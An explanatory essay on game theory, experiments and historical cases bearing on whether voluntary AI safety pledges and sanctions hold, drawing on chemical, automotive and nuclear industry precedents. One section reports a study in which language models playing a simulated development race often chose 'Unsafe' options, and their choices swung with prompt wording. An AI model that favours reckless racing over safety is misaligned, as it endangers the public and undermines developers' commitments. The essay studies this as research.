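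The theorem also allows arrangements that fall short of mutual restraint. In the two-firm game, A could release alone half the time and average 7.5, while B gets only the 4 it could secure by itself. Conditional commitments can also harm the public. Kalai and colleagues point out that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, each does best by charging the monopoly price. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which could exist in practice.

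In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing an action. Suppose both firms submit a program that holds if the other program is an exact copy and releases otherwise. Both firms then hold, and a firm that submitted any other program would get a payoff of at most 4.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle" because two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if their text differs. They instead study programs that run the other program rather than compare its text, so differences in wording don't matter.

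If two programs each run the other before deciding, neither will ever finish. One way to avoid this is for a program to hold immediately with a small probability, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. With the payoffs of the two-firm game, neither firm can gain by submitting a different program as long as that probability is at most one in four.

The model describes programs rather than firms, but Cooper and colleagues suggest that it could also represent institutions that are transparent to each other. For two companies, the nearest equivalent might be published rules that their managers cannot change. The brittleness would matter there too, since two safety policies with the same effect may be worded quite differently.

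*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) finds that when players have private information, such commitments can reach only outcomes in which no player gains by misrepresenting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players who can also make their disclosures conditional reach an efficient outcome that ordinary disclosure cannot. For instance, a developer might reveal its progress only to a rival that had agreed to do the same.

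### When others cannot quite see the commitment

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that a commitment can lose all its value if others have even a slight chance of observing it wrongly. To see why, suppose that in the entry game the incumbent can pay 1 to bind itself to fight, and the entrant receives a report, wrong 1% of the time, on whether it has done so.

If the entrant is certain that the incumbent will bind itself, it will treat any contrary report as an error and stay out. The incumbent can then save 1 by not binding itself, so the entrant's certainty is misplaced. If neither player randomizes, the incumbent does not bind itself in the only equilibrium, and the entrant comes in regardless of the report.

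Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium in which both firms randomize, which comes close to the original result when errors are rare. In this example, the incumbent binds itself about 99.7% of the time. The entrant stays out if it receives a report that the incumbent is bound, and otherwise enters about 0.4% of the time. The incumbent earns about 299, as much as it would if the entrant could see perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave reasons for expecting players to settle on this equilibrium rather than Bagwell's.

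The objection is weaker if a contract specifies how a firm must respond to a report. Suppose B must hold when an inspector reports that A has held, and release when the inspector reports that A has released. B must then act on a surprising report even if it thinks the report is mistaken. A therefore does best to hold if the inspector is wrong less than 2/9 of the time (about 22%).

Errors still cause harm. If the inspector is wrong one time in ten, B releases one time in ten even though A has kept its word. B then averages 6.3 instead of 6, so it profits from false alarms and should not be the inspector.

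### When irrevocable commitments make matters worse

A player that can make binding promises can usually make binding threats too. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The second player can then destroy both players, but a threat to do so is normally empty. If the second player can irrevocably commit to carrying out the threat unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

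Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in whatever order they make them. The two-firm game isn't resilient, since B's matching commitment raises both firms' payoffs from 4 to 6. Landis and Schwartzbach show that checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general, but can be done efficiently when there are only two players and both can see every move. A regulator that gave several firms new ways to bind themselves might therefore be unable to work out all the consequences.

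Committing first is generally an advantage, so firms may rush to do it. In the two-firm game, each firm would like to announce that it will hold with 60% probability if the other always holds, and will release otherwise. If one firm announces first, the other does best to accept. If both commit at the same moment, neither condition is met and both must release, which leaves each worse off than under the simple matching commitment.

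In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for these reasons. Besides extortion, they worry about commitments that nobody can stop when something goes wrong. Their examples include the Soviet Perimeter system, meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, and an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the missile defence system but trusted it.

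A human override would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken the commitment, because a rival could hope that someone would use it. For a safety pledge, the better compromise may be to let an independent body grant exceptions, so that the firm that wants to release cannot excuse itself.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In the models so far, one or two firms work out their best moves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* instead models 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. In each round of a race, a developer can take safety precautions or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains.

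A race lasts about 100 rounds, and the prize is 10,000. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%, and ignore the small sums that developers earn and spend along the way. Two careful developers then average 50 a round each, and two reckless ones average 30. A reckless developer facing a careful one averages 60, and the careful one gets almost nothing, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. At risks between about 33% and 78%, developers would do better if everyone were careful, but imitation leads most of them to be reckless.

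In the model, each pair of developers can then commit to precautions before the race. The commitment applies only if both agree to it. A developer that breaks it is slowed, in the main case from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a careful rival. If the rival imposes this sanction, rather than an outside institution, the rival also slows itself down. Refusing to commit brings no sanction, but a rival that was willing to commit will then skip precautions too.

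At low risks, most developers openly refuse to commit. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the commitment and punish anyone who breaks it. At higher risks, most developers take precautions without committing. If punishing a violator slows the punisher too much, some developers commit without intending to comply.

The paper compares this with a rule that punishes all reckless developers, whether or not they made a commitment. When sanctions are effective and take little to impose, this rule also suppresses racing at risks below 33%, where racing benefits the developers collectively. The paper calls this over-regulation, but its calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, a 30% risk would be much harder to justify, and the freedom to refuse the commitment would be a serious weakness.

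Commitments do less to prevent recklessness in the dilemma range when the sanction is weak. If an institution reduces a cheat's speed by only 0.5, the cheat still moves as fast as a careful developer.

Whoever enforces a commitment also needs a reason to look for breaches. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to an earlier version of the same race. A regulator can pay for good detection methods or do without them, and developers see its choice before deciding how careful to be.

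Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can discourage good detection, because a regulator that deters all unsafe behaviour catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. In their model, good detection costs a regulator 1 per developer. If it deters all unsafe behaviour, and the government always finds out about missed breaches, any payment above 1 makes good detection worthwhile. Because this scheme relies on the government discovering missed breaches, the government still needs some ability to monitor developers itself.

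### Minimum standards that lower safety

A minimum standard binds every firm it covers, whether or not the firm has promised anything. It works only if an inspector can measure the required quality and a regulator keeps products that fall short off the market. A standard that is too weak or covers the wrong firms can make products less safe.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a sequential game between two firms in a supply chain. A developer first builds a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the firms share the revenue.

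In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety and each firm gets half. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, both firms add 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than its current level. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of about 0.005, whereas it would earn nothing by withdrawing. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

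With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A standard of 0.40, for example, would reduce safety by a fifth. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. A standard above 0.50 cannot make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation, but the developer can still push much of the cost onto the specialist.

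Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire in this way whenever each firm gets a share of the revenue. Their proof assumes that only the specialist has to meet the standard, that the developer moves first, and that the cost of each further improvement rises as in the example. The two firms are partners, so the result does not carry over directly to competitors, which have no reason to make up for a rival's lack of safety work.

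In the model, the remedy is a regulatory standard for both firms. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, each adds 0.5 and the final product is twice as safe as without regulation. Each firm also earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. A non-binding agreement could not achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

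## What do experiments show about promises and sanctions?

In the two-firm game, B should keep its promise if releasing alone is worth 5 and break it if releasing alone is worth 9. An experiment in Barcelona tested nearly the same prediction.

### Changing one payoff

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, recruited 252 people, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds, each with an anonymous partner drawn at random from a small group. Both partners chose simultaneously between a cooperative action and a selfish one, which correspond to holding and releasing. In most sessions, one partner first stated an intended action on a form, which the other read before choosing.

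In one version, each person got 90 pesetas if both held and 70 if both released. If only one held, that person got 10 and the other got 80. This is a stag hunt with the feature that worried Aumann. Someone who plans to release gets 80 rather than 70 if the partner holds, and so has a reason to falsely promise to hold. Holding is worthwhile only for someone at least 86% sure that the partner will hold too.

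Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma that differed from this version in a single number. Releasing alone paid 120 instead of 80.

| When the sender wrote the message | Payoff from releasing alone | Participants | Senders who said they would hold | Of those, share who did hold | Pairs in which both held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 80 | 36 | – | – | 13% |
| After choosing | 80 | 36 | 82% | 57% | 38% |
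| Before choosing | 80 | 24 | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| Before choosing | 120 | 18 | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When releasing alone paid 80, almost everyone promised to hold, kept the promise and believed their partner's. When it paid 120, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma, most people still promised to hold, but nine in ten of them released. Their partners expected this and released too. Only 18 people played the prisoner's dilemma, but the difference is far too large to be explained by a few unusual participants.

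A sender gained 30 pesetas, or about 20 US cents, by breaking a promise that the partner trusted. The participants therefore kept their word when they expected to be believed and being believed made honesty more profitable, not simply because they had put it in writing.

Charness ran two more versions of the stag hunt, in which holding alone paid 50 in one and nothing in the other, and the results hardly changed. Across all three versions, both partners held 86% of the time with a message and 16% without one. The version that paid 50 is the stag hunt used earlier to explain Aumann's objection, with every payoff multiplied by ten and increased by 30. A firm in that game would have been right to believe its rival, at least if the rival behaved like the students who played it in Barcelona.

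### Pledges made after the decision

Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument would be more convincing if the speaker chose an action before sending the message. Charness tested this by making senders record their choice first. When they did, only 57% of the promises to hold were true (see table).

Of the six groups that played this way, two held nearly all the time, two soon released nearly all the time, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. In theory the order should make no difference, because the partner sees only the message either way. Charness suggests that deciding before sending the message draws attention to the sender's motive for misleading the partner. If so, competitors may trust a pledge less when the firm making it has already settled its release plans.

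Competitors also tend to exchange pledges, whereas only one partner wrote a message in these sessions. Charness describes a 1997 experiment in which Clark, Kay and Sefton had both players announce their intentions at the same time in a game of Aumann's type. Even when both announced that they would hold, players held only 50% of the time. They also tested a game in which a player who released got the same amount whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to lure the partner into holding. In that game, players held 96% of the time after both had promised to.

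This suggests that Aumann's objection has some force when both sides speak. But when Charness used the 1997 payoffs with one-way written messages, both partners held in 84% of cases. The difference may come from the number of speakers, the written form of the messages, or the different participants.

### Promises that cost money to keep

Keeping a promise in a stag hunt is consistent with subgame perfection, since mutual restraint is an equilibrium. It is a harder test of the theory when keeping the promise lowers a player's payoff and nobody can enforce it.

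Economists often use a trust game to study promises and sanctions. An investor decides whether to hand over money, and an allocator then decides whether to share the returns or keep them. An allocator who cares only about money keeps everything, so by backward induction the investor should never invest.

In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let the second player in a game of this kind send the first a message before play began. Promises made the second players more likely to cooperate and the first players more willing to trust them. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to the guilt people feel when they let down someone they believe is counting on them. Enough guilt would make B hold in the two-firm game, just as a large enough penalty would.

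Talk does not always help so much. Duffy and Feltovich noted in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2000) that nobody had compared the effect of talk with that of seeing a person's past actions. Bracht and Feltovich later did so in a trust game, where investors received a message from the allocator, saw the allocator's previous decision, or did both. Seeing the previous decision made cooperation substantially more common, while messages had little effect.

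An investor in such a game may learn more from one past decision than from any number of assurances. Allocators also have a reason to behave well if they know that the next investor will see what they do. But a firm that has never faced a large temptation to break a pledge may have no relevant past decision for others to examine.

### Talk and fines in a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the claim that when people are strongly tempted to break a commitment, it is credible only if an outside authority enforces it. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements without force behind them are only words.

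The experiments modeled shared resources such as fisheries and grazing land. Participants divided tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed return, while in the other, each token invested lowered the average return for everyone using it. Each participant gained by investing more in the second than was good for the group.

Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could repeatedly sanction each other. A third set talked once and could then repeatedly sanction each other.

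Talk alone improved results, although the participants' agreements were not binding. Fines alone helped much less, because the fines and the fees for imposing them used up much of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom concluded more generally that isolated, anonymous people overuse a shared resource, and that letting them communicate reduces the overuse, contrary to what game theory predicts.

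In a later experiment by Ostrom and researchers at two American universities, participants moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news report on the experiment, reports that communication worked better than penalties.

These findings count against the simplest version of the theory, in which only changes to the payoffs matter. But the promises may not have been the only cause of the results, because a conversation can also help people understand the game, find out who is inclined to cooperate and come to think of themselves as a group. The participants also made a series of decisions together, so they could respond to a breach in later rounds.

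Public review is a milder form of pressure than a fine. In 2016 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a process modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Members of a group set a target, pledged contributions and then decided how much to pay towards avoiding a shared loss. Groups whose members reviewed each other's efforts set higher targets and pledged more than groups without a review, but they contributed little more, so judging the review by pledges alone would have overstated its success.

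In 2000, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's theorem that a commitment can lose its value if others may observe it wrongly. First movers in their experiment largely kept the advantage that they should have lost under the theorem. A small risk of error may therefore matter less in practice than in theory, although the experiment concerned moves that players could not take back, not promises.

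### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, shows how people treat a rival whose restraint they can see. 340 people completed the online experiment, each playing a company in a technology race against one rival. They had no opportunity to make promises.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

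The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

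The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose it about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice of gamble, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the gamble they chose did not predict how often they did. In a treatment added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

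The lack of difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% is surprising given the payoffs. Suppose each player is either always Safe or always Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a Safe player expects 59 units against a Safe rival and 5 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player expects 49 and 27 in the same two cases. Being Safe is better only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be Safe. With a maximum risk of 90%, an Unsafe player expects just 12 and 7 in those cases, so being Safe is better even if the rival has only a 3% chance of being Safe.

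Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Choosing Unsafe once and Safe in every other round was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. Even in the riskiest treatment, this carried only about a 10% chance of a setback over nine rounds. That could explain some of the Unsafe choices, but it hardly explains why more than half of all choices were Unsafe.

### Responding to the rival

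The researchers then looked for other patterns, so these results are more tentative than tests of registered predictions. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the fullest analysis, if someone was level with the rival, had just chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, they would choose it about 65% of the time when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

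In a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was about half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have been less careful than others from the start.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been Safe, being a step further ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, enough to lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis. For a player who had just been Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The data are compatible with a fear of falling behind, but they don't support a claim as strong as the one in the title.

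Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. If this is because people answer restraint with restraint, a pledge might help by getting both sides to begin safely. But the same pattern could arise because some participants are more reckless than others, which a pledge would not change. The paper proposes adding commitments and monitoring to future versions of the race.

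### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. They compared the language models with the human participants and with an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players copy successful strategies. The table shows how often different players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
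| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary model, main setting | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Humans, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same overall rate as the humans but made its choices differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a human's next move, but it predicted very little about GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like the humans in this respect, although it chose Unsafe only 22% of the time over the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 followed the payoffs much more closely than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

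Small changes to the instructions could outweigh all of this. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from most cautious to most willing to take risks raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. To predict how such a system would act, a rival would need to see its instructions as well as its record.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among those compared with humans. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model can therefore make choices that look strategic without being able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and limited to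 the models and prompts they tested.

### From small stakes to sunk investment

Overall, people in the trust and shared-resource experiments kept unenforced promises more often than subgame perfection predicts. How far this carries over to firms depends partly on the stakes. Keeping a promise may cost a participant no more than the price of a meal, and guilt could easily outweigh that. There is no reason to expect guilt to grow in proportion to the money, so a person who would not lie for a few dollars might lie for a fortune. Small stakes don't guarantee honesty either, since most senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma lied even though they could earn no more than about 80 US cents in a round.

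The form of communication also matters. Participants who discuss a shared resource face to face can question each other and notice reluctance. Charness suggests that breaking an agreement may feel more like violating a social norm when the communication was more personal, and ranks computer signals as the least personal, followed by written notes and then conversation in person. A company's published pledge is closer to the written note. The people who wrote it may also have left by the time it matters, and their successors may feel no guilt about breaking a promise they never made.

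None of these experiments has participants sink money into a product and then decide whether to keep a pledge not to release it. In the trust game, the investor has already handed over money when the allocator decides whether to keep a promise. The investor's position resembles that of a firm that relied on its rival's pledge and may already have lost money by holding back, but the allocator has not sunk anything.

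Charness's comparison still bears indirectly on the question. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differed only in the payoff for being the only player to break a promise. People nearly always kept their promises when that payoff was 80 and nearly always broke them when it was 120. Earlier investment in capacity can also make it more profitable to be the only firm that breaks a pledge. If it does, a firm's record from before the investment will be a poor guide to what it does afterwards.

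A direct test could use the two-firm game, giving every participant a product and a chance to pledge not to release it, but making a randomly chosen half pay for the product first. Everyone would then face the same payoffs from holding or releasing it, so backward induction predicts that both groups would release equally often. If those who had paid released more often, the sunk-cost fallacy would be a likely reason. In a second treatment, the payment could also buy extra capacity that made releasing alone more profitable. Comparing the two treatments would separate the effect of having spent the money from the effect of what it bought.

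## How have voluntary pledges fared in older industries?

Firms often make pledges because they expect a law if they don't. Economists who study pollution call these pledges voluntary agreements. Some have modelled the threat of legislation, and others have measured what the pledges achieved in industries with expensive, long-lived plants.

### Pledges under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator who offers a polluting firm an agreement, knowing that the legislature may pass a law if the firm refuses. For example, if the law would cost the firm 50 and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm will accept an agreement that costs it up to 20. In the model, the firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely to pass.

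Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost no agreement of this kind is legally binding. In his model the firm can therefore sign and then do nothing. The moves come in this order:

1. The regulator and the firm agree how much pollution the firm will cut. If they can't agree, the regulator asks for a law at once.
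2. The firm keeps the agreement or breaks it.
3. If the firm breaks it, the regulator asks the legislature for a law.
4. The firm lobbies the legislators, who pass a weaker law than the public would want, and the firm obeys it.

To see when the firm keeps its word, suppose that each unit of pollution it cuts is worth 1 to the public, and that cutting B units costs the firm B²/200. The best cut for society is then 100 units. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that legislators give to public welfare rather than to the firm's contributions. By Glachant's formulas, the law will require a cut of 100w, and obeying and lobbying together will cost the firm 50w. If w is 0.5, the firm spends 12.5 to cut the required 50 units and another 12.5 on lobbying.

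If the firm breaks the agreement, it bears this cost one period later, so it multiplies the cost by its discount factor d. It keeps the agreement if B²/200 ≤ 50dw, which means B ≤ 100√(dw).

| Weight legislators give to public welfare | Cut the law would require | Largest pledge a patient firm keeps (d = 0.9) | Largest pledge an impatient firm keeps (d = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
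| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

With these costs, a pledge can achieve more than the law whenever d is greater than w. In *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant (2007) similarly concludes that non-binding agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily.

However, the pledge's advantage over the law is largest in the first row, where the pledge achieves least. Real programmes may often fall in that row. The magazine Resources (2007) reported that most of them deal with pollutants that no law yet covers and for which legislative authority may be hard to obtain.

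The regulator's threat is credible in this model because, after a breach, the regulator prefers even a weak law to none. With w at 0.5 and d at 0.9, refusing to sign costs the firm 25, while signing and then breaking the agreement costs it 22.5. Every firm therefore signs, including one that only wants to delay the law, so signing doesn't show what a firm intends to do.

A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by cutting some pollution before anyone asks. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who has to work to get a law passed, and who works less hard if the firm has already made some cuts. Suppose that the law would require the full 100 units, which would cost the firm 50 and leave the public 50 better off, and that the effort needed to pass it with probability p costs the regulator 50p². The regulator will choose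 a probability of 50%, and the firm will agree to cut up to 71 units to avoid the law. If the firm first cuts 22.5 units, at a cost of only 2.5, the law would achieve less, so the regulator will choose a probability of 30%. The firm will then agree to cut no more than 58 units in total.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

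The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices. A firm needed a plan for reducing waste, for instance, but could decide how much to reduce. Firms also assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic-release reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

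Membership grew from about 130 firms in 1990 to 160 by 1996. Members were larger and better known than other firms and depended more on chemicals. They also polluted more than comparable firms. King and Lenox had expected this, because a firm with a poor record gains most from a membership that makes it look like the others.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms. Because it allowed for those differences, the second analysis could use only evidence from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis showed any sign that members improved faster.

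King and Lenox also compared firms with their own past. The chemical industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after 1990 than before, but the programme's members continued at about their old pace. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at that total might have judged the programme a success.

The members' poor results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they really were. They may also have already made the easy improvements, which would have left less room for further cuts.

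### Outside certification

The association later changed its name to the American Chemistry Council and tightened the programme. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that outsiders would verify a new mandatory security programme. In the trade press, Basta described compliance and auditing as mandatory. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes often use outside inspectors and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

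With outside auditors, a firm could no longer just vouch for itself. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether the firm has suitable procedures and follows them, not whether it has reached a given level of emissions. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before these changes, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution.

### The European carmakers' promise

European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions followed nearly the same sequence as Glachant's model. In December 1994 Europe's environment ministers asked the European Commission to study whether average emissions from new cars could be cut to 120 grams per kilometre. The Commission's environment department wanted taxes or penalties, while its industry department preferred to negotiate.

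In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) used the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include papers from the European manufacturers' association, to study the negotiations. She found that the companies accepted an agreement as a lesser evil because the European Parliament could have tightened a binding directive. In her view, the industry department did more than the companies' lobbying to bring about the agreement.

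In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Across all new cars sold in the European Union, the average fell from about 186 grams to about 154 over that period, roughly 70% of the promised reduction. By then the European Commission had proposed a law, which the EU adopted in April 2009.

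The promise applied to the association as a whole, so no company had its own share to meet. The companies also started far apart. Milor reports that in 1995 Daimler-Benz's cars emitted over a third more per kilometre than PSA's.

Suppose ten carmakers jointly promise to act so that the government won't pass a law. Keeping the promise would cost each company 10, and the law would cost each 30. If one company's breach raises the chance of the law by only 10 percentage points, the breach saves that company 10 and costs it 3 on average. Each company therefore does nothing, and the law is passed for all of them.

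A joint promise can still succeed if breaking it is certain to trigger the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms will then take part even though others contribute nothing. In the example, four carmakers could do all the work for 25 each. If one left, the other three would have to pay about 33 each and would prefer the law, under which each of the four would pay 30. All four therefore stay in. But the other six pay nothing, and the arrangement works only if each of the four knows that the promise will fail if it leaves.

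The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a target average of 130 grams, to be met through better vehicle technology, and gave each manufacturer its own target. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, a manufacturer whose fleet exceeded its limit had to pay for every car it registered. Until 2018 the charge per car was €5 for the first gram over the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 5 grams would have owed €235 million, whatever its competitors did.

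### What long-lived model lines did

A carmaker designs a model years before launch, then makes and sells it for several more years with tooling that has little value for anything else. The average for 2008 therefore depended heavily on designs the companies had chosen and paid for in the early 2000s, when any penalty was years away. At a discount rate of 10%, a company choosing a design in 2002 would have valued a charge starting in 2012 at only 39% of its amount. In Glachant's model, a firm that discounts the threat this heavily keeps only a modest pledge.

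These investments also delayed the punishment. By the time it was clear the companies would miss the target, they could not quickly redesign the cars they were selling. The law counted only the cleanest 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012, rising to 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and all of them from 2015. The European Parliament explains that lawmakers phased the limit in to respect the industry's planning and production cycles. They were adapting to investments that an earlier law might have prevented.

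Fixing the consequences in advance would have left less room for this. Cordes reported on a proposal in Brussels to let policymakers penalize breaches of a voluntary agreement and automatically propose a binding law. The 2009 regulation gave early notice of the next target, 95 grams for 2020, so that manufacturers could plan for it before paying for their next generation of cars.

Average emissions fell to about 120 grams in 2015, well below the limit. They fell by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015, compared with about 2.5 grams a year under the promise. But these are laboratory results, which a penalty based on them gives firms a reason to improve even if emissions on the road fall less. The gap between laboratory and road emissions grew from roughly a tenth in 2001 to roughly two fifths in 2015, so the real improvement was much smaller.

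### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in a 1994 book and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute's inspectors visit each plant and grade it, and the chief executives of the operating companies see how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade both embarrasses an operator and raises its insurance costs.

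The institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Sunk investment helps this kind of enforcement. Once a company has built a reactor, most of its future earnings depend on permission to run it. If a plant earns 100 a year above its running costs and skipping safety work would save 5, even a 6% chance of a year's shutdown makes skipping the work unprofitable. The carmakers' tooling, by contrast, kept earning money after they missed their target. Whether sunk investment strengthens or weakens a pledge depends on whether a breach can stop the firm from using what it has built.

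The operators also had less reason to skimp on safety than most competing firms do. There were few of them, and King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between them. Unlike firm A in the two-firm game, an operator could spend more on safety without fear of losing customers to a less careful rival.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. Every US operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the accident.

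### What firms would have done anyway

A firm may pledge only what it already plans to do. In 1996 PSA and Renault promised to reduce their cars' average emissions to 150 grams by 2005. By Milor's figures, PSA was already at 153.3 and Renault at 159.6, so their pledges amounted to cuts of 2% and 6% over nine years. The German carmakers promised a 25% cut, but measured it from 1990, when their emissions had peaked. The French companies remarked that the Germans had chosen that year "as if by chance", implying the choice was deliberate.

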